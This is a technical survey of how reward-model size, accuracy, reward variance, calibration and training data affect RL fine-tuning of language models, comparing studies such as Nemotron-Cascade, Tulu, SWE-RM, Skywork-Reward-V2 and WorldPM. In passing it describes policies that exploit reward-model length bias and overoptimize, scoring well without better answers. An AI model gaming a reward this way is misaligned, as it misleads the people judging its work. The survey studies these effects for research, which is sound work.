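In Nvidia's early runs, training with the 7B reward model collapsed after a few hundred steps. Wang and colleagues found three measures that help, including a small KL penalty and a change to how the loss is averaged over tokens. Normally every token in the batch counts equally, so a 4,000-token rollout has four times the influence of a 1,000-token one. If long rollouts also score higher, the update favors length even more. Averaging within each rollout first gives every rollout the same weight.

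The third measure, reward shaping, limits the effect of outliers. It subtracts the group's mean from each score, divides by the standard deviation and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes extreme values toward 1 or −1. If eight rollouts score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 30, the top score leads the next by four times the spread of the other seven. After shaping, the lead is 1.8 times their spread, so the differences among those seven count for more in the update.

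This is how the 7B reward model did with the AceReason policy, at the best checkpoint before collapse:

| Measures | Step | ArenaHard | With style control | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, equal weight per rollout | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, equal weight per rollout, reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The measures let training run longer, but the last 400 steps were of doubtful value because they raised the plain ArenaHard score by 2 points while lowering both the style-controlled score and AIME25. Judged by substance, the run without reward shaping ended with the better policy. Every row includes the KL penalty, so the table can't show how much the penalty contributed.

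With the 72B reward model, the same measures made almost no difference. The policy scored 89.1 on style-controlled ArenaHard and 73.8 on AIME25 with all three measures, and 89.4 and 75.0 with none. Wang and colleagues conclude that a large reward model's scores are accurate and consistent enough to make the measures unnecessary. But the 72B test used a different policy, the 8B one. The two policies had different training histories, and one may have been easier to train, which could partly explain the difference in stability between the two sets of runs.

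### Collapse on unfamiliar prompts

Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made Nvidia's RL runs unstable, and some runs collapsed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to misleading scores on unfamiliar prompts, so they drew their RL prompts from the reward model's own preference dataset. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, because later training stages had more reliable checks for those subjects. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the AIME25 score by 2 percent.

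This restriction only controls the prompts, and the policy's answers still change during training. Wang and colleagues say that the 72B model handled unfamiliar answers better than smaller ones did, which is their main argument for using a model that large. But they don't break down the collapses by reward-model size, so it isn't clear whether a 72B model would also have prevented collapse when training on unfamiliar prompts.

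The Tulu experiments suggest that a larger reward model helps with some unfamiliar prompts but not others. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, GSM8K scores were lower when the RL prompts came from anywhere other than UltraFeedback. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70B models brought large improvements, and the best policy reached 62 percent, up from 46 percent before RL. But the 70B UltraFeedback model also did poorly with mathematics prompts from other sources. In the Llama 3 experiment, which used a 70B reward model, switching to a pool with more mathematics and code prompts lowered the policy's average score from 65.8 to 58.9, below its score of 61.3 before RL. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, and the paper doesn't explain why.

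Even on familiar prompts, the 72B reward model had weaknesses. IFEval scores fell after RL, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to a conflict between what people prefer and following instructions strictly. They also needed a separate rule against mixing languages. If a response to an English prompt contained words from another language, even in the reasoning, they set its reward 10 points below the lowest in the batch. A reward model of any size could not have penalized mixing in the reasoning, because it normally receives only the final answer.

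### Why the gains differ

| | Tulu 2 | GLM-4 | Nemotron-Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 13B, after supervised training | 9B, after supervised training | 7B, after RL on mathematics and code |
| Reward models | 13B and 70B | 9B and 32B | 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B |
| Reward-model data | 61,000 or 260,000 preference pairs | Chat preferences and correctness labels | 82,000 preference pairs |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO and GRPO | GRPO |
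| Rollouts per prompt | 1 | 1 to 16 | 8 |
| KL penalty | 0.05 for 13B, 0.0325 for 70B | Yes | None in the standard recipe |
| Gain from the largest reward model | 0.2 to 0.6 points on 11 benchmarks | 0.6 to 1.6 points on 5 benchmarks | Best style-controlled ArenaHard, about 3 points on AIME25 |

The KL penalty is probably the most important difference. In the 2022 experiments, reward-model size made little difference until the policy had moved well away from its starting point, and a penalty keeps the policy close to that point. Nvidia's recipe had no penalty, and its learning rate was twice that of the Tulu runs. This explanation is an inference, because the papers don't compare how far their policies moved, but it is directly supported by the Tulu experiment, where weakening the penalty widened the gap between the 13B and 70B reward models.

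Tuning may exaggerate the gap in Nvidia's comparison. Ivison and colleagues chose the penalty for each size separately, which made their comparison fair to the 13B model. Wang and colleagues describe a single recipe for all four sizes, and it leaves out the measures that their 7B model needed for stability. A developer with a 7B reward model would add those measures, and might close part of the gap with little extra computation, whereas the 72B model added 39 percent to the operations in the earlier worked example.

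The choice of benchmark also affects how much benefit is visible. An average over 11 tests dilutes any benefit, because several of the tests measure things that preference training hardly affects, such as factual knowledge. Style-controlled ArenaHard concentrates on open-ended answers, which Nvidia's reward models were trained to score. Hou and colleagues saw the clearest gains where their reward model had been trained on correctness labels. Judging correctness takes knowledge and reasoning ability, and larger pretrained models have more of both.

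The conflict between AlignBench and ArenaHard is harder to explain, because both test open-ended answers, yet training with the 9B reward model gave better results on AlignBench and training with the largest gave better results on ArenaHard. Overfitting to noisy preferences could explain this, but so could answer length. If the 9B reward model encouraged longer answers and AlignBench's judge favored them, the policy would have scored well without giving better answers. Hou and colleagues report that answers grew longer during training, especially under GRPO, but they don't compare the growth for the two reward models. Scoring their policies again with a correction for length would show whether length accounts for the 9B model's advantage.

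## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Answer length or noisy labels may explain the AlignBench result, but a more accurate reward model can also train a worse policy for a more general reason. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, whereas the RL update also depends on how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences in theory and tested them with models of up to 8B parameters.

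### Reward variance and the flat objective

For a given prompt, reward variance is the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy would write. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Answers that the policy hardly ever writes contribute almost nothing, unless their scores are extreme.

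Suppose a policy writes one of three answers, each with probability 1/3, and two reward models score them as follows:

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Narrow scores | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 3 of 3 |
| Wide scores | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 |

The narrow scores are perfectly accurate, but the policy can barely raise its average score under them. That average is 0.501, and writing the best answer every time would raise it to only 0.502. Training follows the slope of the average score. For each answer, the slope is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. For the best answer, the slope is 0.0003 with the narrow scores and 0.14 with the wide ones. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, true quality at first rises 250 times as fast with the wide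 scores, even though they put the two weaker answers in the wrong order.

A flat start would matter less if the slope soon became steeper. The main theorem in Razin and colleagues' paper limits how quickly that can happen. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{C}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[R(x,y)]\big]\big)^{1/3}}$$

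where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and the expectation runs over the training prompts. The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The bound holds whether one measures progress by the reward model's own scores or by true quality. If reward variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small as well as the slope, so the slope can't grow quickly.

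The theorem assumes bounded rewards, exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. It covers any policy that picks tokens one at a time from a softmax distribution, as language models do. It shows that learning is slow when variance is very low, but because it gives only a minimum time, learning can be slow at high variance too.

A second theorem, for policies with one adjustable number per answer, compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The other gives one good answer a high score and ranks almost all the rest wrongly, yet training with it raises true quality quickly. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models can also train policies quickly, since both fast and slow ones exist at almost any level of accuracy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, where only the order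 of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The best reward model can also depend on the policy. Suppose answers A and B are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B learns quickly from the first model but slowly from the second, which gives almost all of its answers the same score. In practice, a reward model that detects only gross mistakes might distinguish well between a weak policy's answers but give almost all of a strong policy's answers the same score.

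### Experiments with Pythia and Llama policies

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia policy. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and to relabel the UltraFeedback preference pairs. They then trained five proxy reward models from the same 2.8B network as the policy, so the proxies differed only in their data. The share of prompts with on-policy training pairs, whose answers the policy had generated, ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The other prompts used UltraFeedback's own pairs. A sixth reward model used the gold scores but shrank them by a factor of 1,000 on half the prompts, which left their order unchanged.

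| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
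| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team rescaled every model's scores to the same overall variance, measured over 10 answers to each of 500 prompts. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of overall variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the gold model, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which can't help a policy choose among its answers to a given prompt.

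The experiments used RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares rollouts for the same prompt, but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. Training on the shrunken gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward, although its gains leveled off sooner. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

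These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the negative figure for on-policy accuracy is probably due to the artificial one. Reward variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained proxies in the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that choosing a reward model by its accuracy on other models' answers is risky, because a developer who did so would have picked the proxy with no on-policy pairs, which was the worst of the five at ranking the policy's own answers.

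Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, of up to about 3B parameters, with four public reward models. No reward model was best for every policy. A 2B model that scored 65.4 on RewardBench had the highest reward variance for all the initial policies. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise with them. The largest reward model, at 8B, scored 74.5 on RewardBench, lower than the other 2B model (88.4) and the 3B model (90.9). The developers had trained these reward models differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

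### What GRPO's division changes

Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 raises reward variance, but Razin and colleagues saw the same trends as before when they tried it in preliminary runs. When scores barely differ, a gradient estimated from a few rollouts may be mostly noise, and the multiplication amplifies that noise too.

GRPO does this multiplication automatically for each prompt, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. So if the scores contain no error, low variance alone doesn't slow GRPO in the way the theorem describes.

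When the reward model's scores contain error, dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a meaningless difference into a strong training signal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the example of eight rollouts, seven with equal scores and one scoring slightly higher. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, the same as if it were the only correct answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on which rollout scores higher.

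A simple model shows how much of an advantage is real. Let a score $R$ be the sum of true quality $q$ and an independent error $e$, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. Because the error is independent, the covariance of $R$ and $q$ is $\sigma_q^2$. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(R, q) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

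The last column below also assumes normal distributions.

| Spread of true quality, $\sigma_q$ | Spread of error, $\sigma_e$ | Correlation | Score variance due to quality | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 50% | 75% |

The first two rows describe the same reward model. It orders 75 percent of pairs correctly when the rollouts differ widely in quality, but only 58 percent when they are closer in quality. To get back to 75 percent, its error would have to be a quarter as large, which would require averaging 16 reward models with independent errors. A larger reward model helps most when rollouts are close in quality, if it makes smaller errors on those pairs.

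The division scales quality and error alike, so it doesn't change the correlation, but it does change how much each group counts. If $\sigma_q$ is 0.025 and $\sigma_e$ is 0.1, the correlation is still 0.24. Without the division, the advantages in this group would be about a fourteenth as large as those in the table's first row. With it, both groups count equally, although 94 percent of the score variance in this group is error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result, that the gradient's minimum noise under GRPO is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

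Developers can also skip dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), only subtracts the group's mean. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved the quality and diversity of the policy's answers with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but had little effect when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. Developers can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the advantages small in groups with nearly equal scores. Either change slows learning on prompts where the small differences are real, so an accurate reward model gains less from it than a noisy one.

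### Random noise and systematic error

Independent errors favor a short answer on one prompt and a formal one on the next, so over many prompts their effects mostly cancel. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes this for GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1. If a grader passes a share $\delta_{FP}$ of wrong answers and fails a share $\delta_{FN}$ of right ones, the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is proportional to

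$$J = 1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}$$

With both error rates at 20 percent, $J$ is 0.6. The policy learns more slowly than with a perfect grader but still moves toward correct answers. Learning stops only when $J$ reaches zero, where the grader does no better than chance.

A reward model's preference for length pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt. In the group with $\sigma_q = 0.25$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, suppose the reward model also adds 0.25 points for each standard deviation of extra length, and that length is unrelated to quality. The score then has a correlation of 0.24 with both length and quality, so training rewards longer answers as strongly as better ones. Averaging over 400 rollouts cuts the random error from 1 to 0.05 but leaves the length effect at 0.25. The policy can also keep adding words after it can no longer improve its answers, which leads to overoptimization.

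Adding parameters to the reward model reduces this kind of error only if it weakens the model's preference for long answers. It could strengthen that preference if the labels favor long answers.

### SWE-RM: equal at selection, unequal in RL

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for coding agents, which fix bugs in real software over many steps. The reward models, which they also call verifiers, read the full record of an agent's attempt and predict whether it solved the problem. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", so it lies between 0 and 1.

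Two early verifiers were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. Selecting with verifier A raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 points, and with verifier B by 4.5. When they were used as reward models in RL, the policy improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed. Both verifiers had 20,000 training examples. A's came from several agents and datasets, with two successes for every failure. B's came from a single dataset, with four failures for every success, and included no attempts by the models B would later score.

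Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but RL uses the score of every rollout. Shum and colleagues therefore added two measures. AUC is the chance that a successful attempt outscores a failed one, and A's was 0.095 higher than B's. To calculate expected calibration error, they sorted attempts into ten bins by score and averaged the gaps between each bin's average score and its success rate, giving more weight to bins with more attempts. If a bin's average score is 0.9 but only 60 percent of its attempts succeed, its gap is 0.3. A's calibration error was about a third of B's.

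Neither measure quite matches what the RL algorithm uses. The team computed AUC on the pooled 16,000 attempts at 500 problems, so a verifier can raise its AUC by recognizing which problems are easy. Their algorithm, GSPO, calculates advantages within each problem, as GRPO does, and subtracting the group's mean removes that information about difficulty. Adding 0.3 to every score would ruin calibration without changing any advantage. The team's mathematical argument for calibration uses the raw score as the reward, and extending it to group-based advantages takes more care than the paper suggests. An AUC calculated separately for each problem would probably predict RL results better.

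Calibration matters more clearly when developers combine the score with another reward. In the team's best setup, the reward was the verifier's score plus 1 if the attempt passed the tests, minus 0.5 if the agent never finished, and with no adjustment otherwise. A policy with 30B total parameters then solved 54.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent when the tests alone supplied the reward. Results on other coding benchmarks followed the same pattern:

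| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated model selected attempts about as well as the better one. But it also had a lower AUC and only 5,000 training examples instead of about 100,000, so poor calibration alone may not explain the drop.

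The paper lists training settings for reward models with 30B, 235B and 480B total parameters but reports results only for the 30B one, which has 3B active, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would be better calibrated. Calibration error was 0.481 with 500 training examples, seven times as high as with 100,000. Changing the training mix from two successes per failure to eight failures per success raised the calibration error on one agent's attempts from 0.080 to 0.349, while the share of problems solved through selection fell only from 62.0 to 60.2 percent.

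### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench 2 scores also predicted selection much better than they predicted PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained an 8B policy that started at an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Training the same starting model on preference pairs without a reward model raised its average to 60.3. PPO reached about that level with every adequate reward model that suited the policy.

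PPO results dropped when the reward model and the policy had different starting models. Malik and colleagues also saw a drop when a reward model trained on only one preference collection scored answers to prompts from another. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap for reward models with a different starting model. That gap would fit Razin and colleagues' theorem that different policies need different reward models, although larger errors on unfamiliar answers could also explain it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

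*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, compares three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with how well those models do in PPO. The rank correlation was 0.37 for the new benchmark and 0.14 and 0.03 for two older ones. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

### What to measure before paying for a larger model

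Static accuracy is still useful for ruling out weak reward models. To choose between a small and a large reward model that are both accurate enough, a developer needs rollouts from the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues used 10 rollouts for each of 500 prompts. Scoring these 5,000 rollouts takes about as much computation as scoring ten training steps of 512 rollouts each, which is little compared with a full run. Reference labels, from people or a stronger judge, are likely to cost more than the scoring.

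The most important figure is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that each reward model orders correctly. With 1,000 labeled pairs and accuracy near 60 percent, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Both models should score the same pairs to make the comparison more precise. It also helps to count how often each model and the labelers prefer the longer answer, because a difference between them suggests a systematic error that overall accuracy can hide.

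The spread of scores within each prompt matters most for algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so a wide spread is no advantage in itself, and the developer has to know how much of the spread reflects real differences in quality. Checking calibration can help. If a Bradley-Terry reward model is well calibrated, labelers should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time when the scores differ by 1. If they prefer it only 55 percent of the time, the model overstates small differences. Repeating these checks on rollouts from a later checkpoint would show whether the larger model keeps its advantage as the policy changes.

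A small gain in on-policy accuracy can reflect a large improvement in the reward model. In the illustration with $\sigma_q = 0.25$, raising the share of correctly ordered pairs from 58 to 62 percent requires cutting the error by more than a third.

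## Skywork-Reward-V2: small reward models trained on more and cleaner data

Better training data can also reduce a reward model's errors, and unlike extra parameters, it adds no compute to an RL step. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight reward models, with 0.6B to 8B parameters, that the Chinese company Skywork AI trained on at least 26 million preference pairs. Averaged over seven benchmarks, six of the eight scored higher than the best earlier open reward model, which has 70B parameters.

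### How Skywork cleaned the data

The team started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 percent of these contained text written by language models, and many of the labels were unreliable.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models noted each pair's task type, how controversial the comparison was, and what a user would want from a good answer. Human annotators then labeled some of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models to check facts or run code, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Language models labeled other pairs, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

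Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the machine-labeled pairs, tested it on the human-labeled ones and used its mistakes to choose what to label next. If the reward model gave the human-preferred answer a probability $p$ of winning, they retrieved $k$ similar pairs:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A wrong prediction therefore led to eight new pairs, a correct one made with 60 percent confidence led to four, and a correct one made with 90 percent confidence led to one. The team repeated this cycle eight times.

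The second stage used no new human labels. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified labels checked the remaining pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label agreed with the human-trained model and with either the other model or a group of language model judges. In a sample, people agreed with 86 percent of the labels this filter kept and 92 percent of the labels it reversed. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering, people agreed with only 71 and 60 percent, respectively.

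About 26 million pairs remained after filtering. The team also reversed the labels on some of the 14 million discarded pairs and added them to the training data for one 8B model. Its average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for at most about $80,000. Elsewhere, the paper says only that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification.

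### Where the small models won and lost

The table compares the Skywork models with the earlier 70B model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. In the hard pairs in RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more attractive style. Ties is the part of RewardBench 2 in which each prompt has several equally good answers.

| Reward model | Average of 7 benchmarks | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
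| Earlier 70B model | 73.8 | 95.1 | 54.0 | 86.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 85.2 | 54.8 | 34.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 90.3 | 59.7 | 48.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 93.4 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 93.7 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 81.2 |

The 1.7B model beat the 70B model on average but did far worse on Ties, the closest test here to ranking answers that differ little in quality. Even the 8B model with the reversed pairs scored 83.9 on Ties, below the 70B model. Clean data made up for size on most of the benchmarks, but not in ranking answers of similar quality, which matters most for scoring a group of similar rollouts.

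Larger models also scored higher within the Qwen3 series, where all the models had the same training data. From 0.6B to 8B, the factuality score on RewardBench 2 rose from 58.2 to 79.8, while the mathematics score rose only from 71.6 to 77.0. Pretraining stores more facts in larger models, and preference pairs probably can't supply many of the facts that smaller models lack. With the same data and a similar size, the reward model that started from Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.5 points higher on average than the one that started from Qwen3 8B, a bigger difference than between Qwen3 1.7B and 8B.

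### Quantity, quality and size

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of cleaning on an earlier version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. These are average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the data accumulated during the first stage:

| Treatment of the data | Starting pairs | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
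| Filtering with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncleaned pairs brought almost no improvement, but 290,000 cleaned pairs, or 1.8 percent of the dataset, were enough for an 8B model to outperform the earlier 70B model. In a separate test of labeling methods, a reward model's score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 74.2 when they followed the full procedure with search and other tools.

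These experiments separate the effects of data quantity and data quality, but they don't test the effect of model size. The team trained models of up to 9B parameters on the cleaned data but ruled out much larger ones, such as 70B, partly because of the cost. The paper therefore doesn't show how well a 70B model would do with the same data. The new 1.7B model differs from the old 70B one in both size and data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either.

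Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *WorldPM*. They fine-tuned 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 on three preference datasets and tested them on PPE, a benchmark that covers both checkable answers and human preferences. In the table below, the first two score columns show averages over PPE's five tests with checkable answers.

| Preference data | Checkable, 7B | Checkable, 72B | Human preference, 7B | Human preference, 72B |
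|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 64.2 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 65.1 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.3 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 68.1 |

The 7B model trained on the largest dataset beat the 72B model trained on either smaller dataset, so data can make up for a tenfold difference in size. But the 72B model's advantage on checkable answers grew from 1.1 points with HelpSteer2 to 5.2 with RLHFlow. Size therefore still matters with good data, and a larger model may get more out of it. The datasets also differ in content, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole trend.

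### What improved with size in WorldPM

*WorldPM* mainly studied how preference models improve with much more data. Researchers from Alibaba and Fudan University trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the answer with more user votes counted as the better one. StackExchange was a much better source than Reddit or Quora. A 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs scored 84.4 on RewardBench when the pairs came from StackExchange, 77.0 when they came from Reddit and 69.0 when they came from Quora.

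Loss fell steadily with more data at every model size on adversarial tests, in which the worse answer contains a planted error or strays from the question. Improvement on the six tests with checkable answers required larger models. The 1.5B model improved on none of them. The 7B model improved slightly on instruction following and one programming test, but got worse on another programming test and on graduate-level science. The 72B model improved on all six.

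More data didn't help on subjective tests, whose labels came from chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Loss soon stopped falling or rose, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of this to style. The models quickly learned that people usually prefer longer answers, but took much longer to learn the exceptions. Early in training, accuracy was 82 percent on pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent on pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same while the second rose slowly.

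Predictions depended less on length and formatting as models and datasets grew. This is more direct evidence than Nvidia had for its view that small reward models respond more to style. The trend also means a larger model can lose points on a test whose labelers favor long answers. After a statistical correction for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on the human-labeled tests, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. More training data still didn't help after the correction, so style can't be the whole explanation.

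### Nvidia's test of a WorldPM start

A developer can fine-tune WorldPM on a smaller preference dataset. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' own tests, starting from WorldPM helped most when the dataset was small. On PPE's mathematics test, it raised the 72B model's score by 7 points with the HelpSteer2 dataset and by about half as much with the RLHFlow dataset.

In tests by Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, training on Nvidia's 82,000 pairs apparently erased the WorldPM version's early lead. The ordinary 72B instruction model finished ahead on RewardBench, 95.15 to 94.08. About three quarters of that gap came from Chat Hard, where the WorldPM version scored 3.3 points lower. Nvidia had built many of its pairs to include polished answers to the wrong question, so a model trained on them may already learn much of what WorldPM learns from StackExchange.

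### Why equal test scores can hide a weakness

Suppose 80 percent of the pairs in a test resemble the training data and 20 percent are unfamiliar. A small reward model trained on clean data correctly ranks 95 percent of the familiar pairs and 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones. A large model trained on noisier data correctly ranks 90 percent of the familiar pairs and 80 percent of the unfamiliar ones, so both models score 88 percent on the test.

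During RL, the policy's answers change. If 70 percent of the pairs are now unfamiliar, the small model's accuracy falls to 70.5 percent and the large model's to 83 percent. These numbers are invented, but the Ties scores suggest that real averages can hide differences like this.

More varied data can reduce this risk because fewer answers will be unfamiliar to the reward model. But even 26 million pairs can't include the answers that a future policy will write, so the RL results are more informative than the benchmarks.

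### What the RL runs add

Both projects trained policies with RL, but on a much smaller scale than their benchmark tests. Liu and colleagues used four reward models, two from the V2 series and two from the company's first generation. The table gives the average score on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
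| First-generation 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First-generation 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Replacing the old 8B reward model with the new 8B model added 9.3 points for one policy and 6.4 for the other, while replacing the old 8B model with the old 27B model added only about 3. The new 4B model also beat the old 27B one, so the advantage of cleaner data carried over from the benchmarks to RL.

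The comparison favors the new models because the RL prompts came from Skywork's own pool of preference data and so resembled the prompts those models were trained on. The 27B model also started from a different network, Gemma 2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Liu and colleagues report no RL runs with the 0.6B and 1.7B models, which had the lowest Ties scores among the Qwen3 models. Their results support replacing an older 27B model with a well-trained 4B one, but not replacing a 70B model with a 1.7B one.

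Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a 32B policy, QwQ-32B, using GRPO with each of two 72B reward models, one of which started from WorldPM. The policy trained with that one scored higher on all eight benchmarks, with gains ranging from 0.1 points on AlpacaEval to 7.9 on an internal coding test. Because the two reward models were the same size, the experiment doesn't show how reward model size affects the policy. The team compared sizes only on fixed tests and with best-of-$n$ selection.

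### Distilling judges into very small reward models

Skywork's method is partly distillation, training a small model to reproduce a larger one's judgments. Judging as a group, the language models that labeled its data averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, below the best 8B reward model's 88.6, but they did better than it on both correctness benchmarks.

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) trained far smaller reward models, with separate 400M models for chat, reasoning and safety. The reasoning model scored 91.2 on the reasoning section of RewardBench, compared with 90.6 for a 70B reward model, but the chat model scored 78.8 on the chat section, compared with the 70B model's 89.7. A single 400M model for all three areas averaged 75.6. Pan's models read two answers together and pick one, whereas the 70B model scored each answer separately, so comparing every pair in a group of eight rollouts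 would take 28 passes instead of 8. Pan did no RL training.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) proposes using a small model to infer the instruction from an answer, with the similarity between the inferred and real instructions as the reward. The paper reports better GRPO results than with small models that judge answers directly. A wrong answer can still make its question obvious, so the method probably detects irrelevance better than factual errors.

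In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report accuracy, speed and RL results for a distilled 1.7B model. They froze the model and trained only a small linear classifier, called a probe, on its internal state. The labels were GPT-4o's judgments of whether science answers met specific criteria. The reward combines the probe's probabilities for all the criteria.

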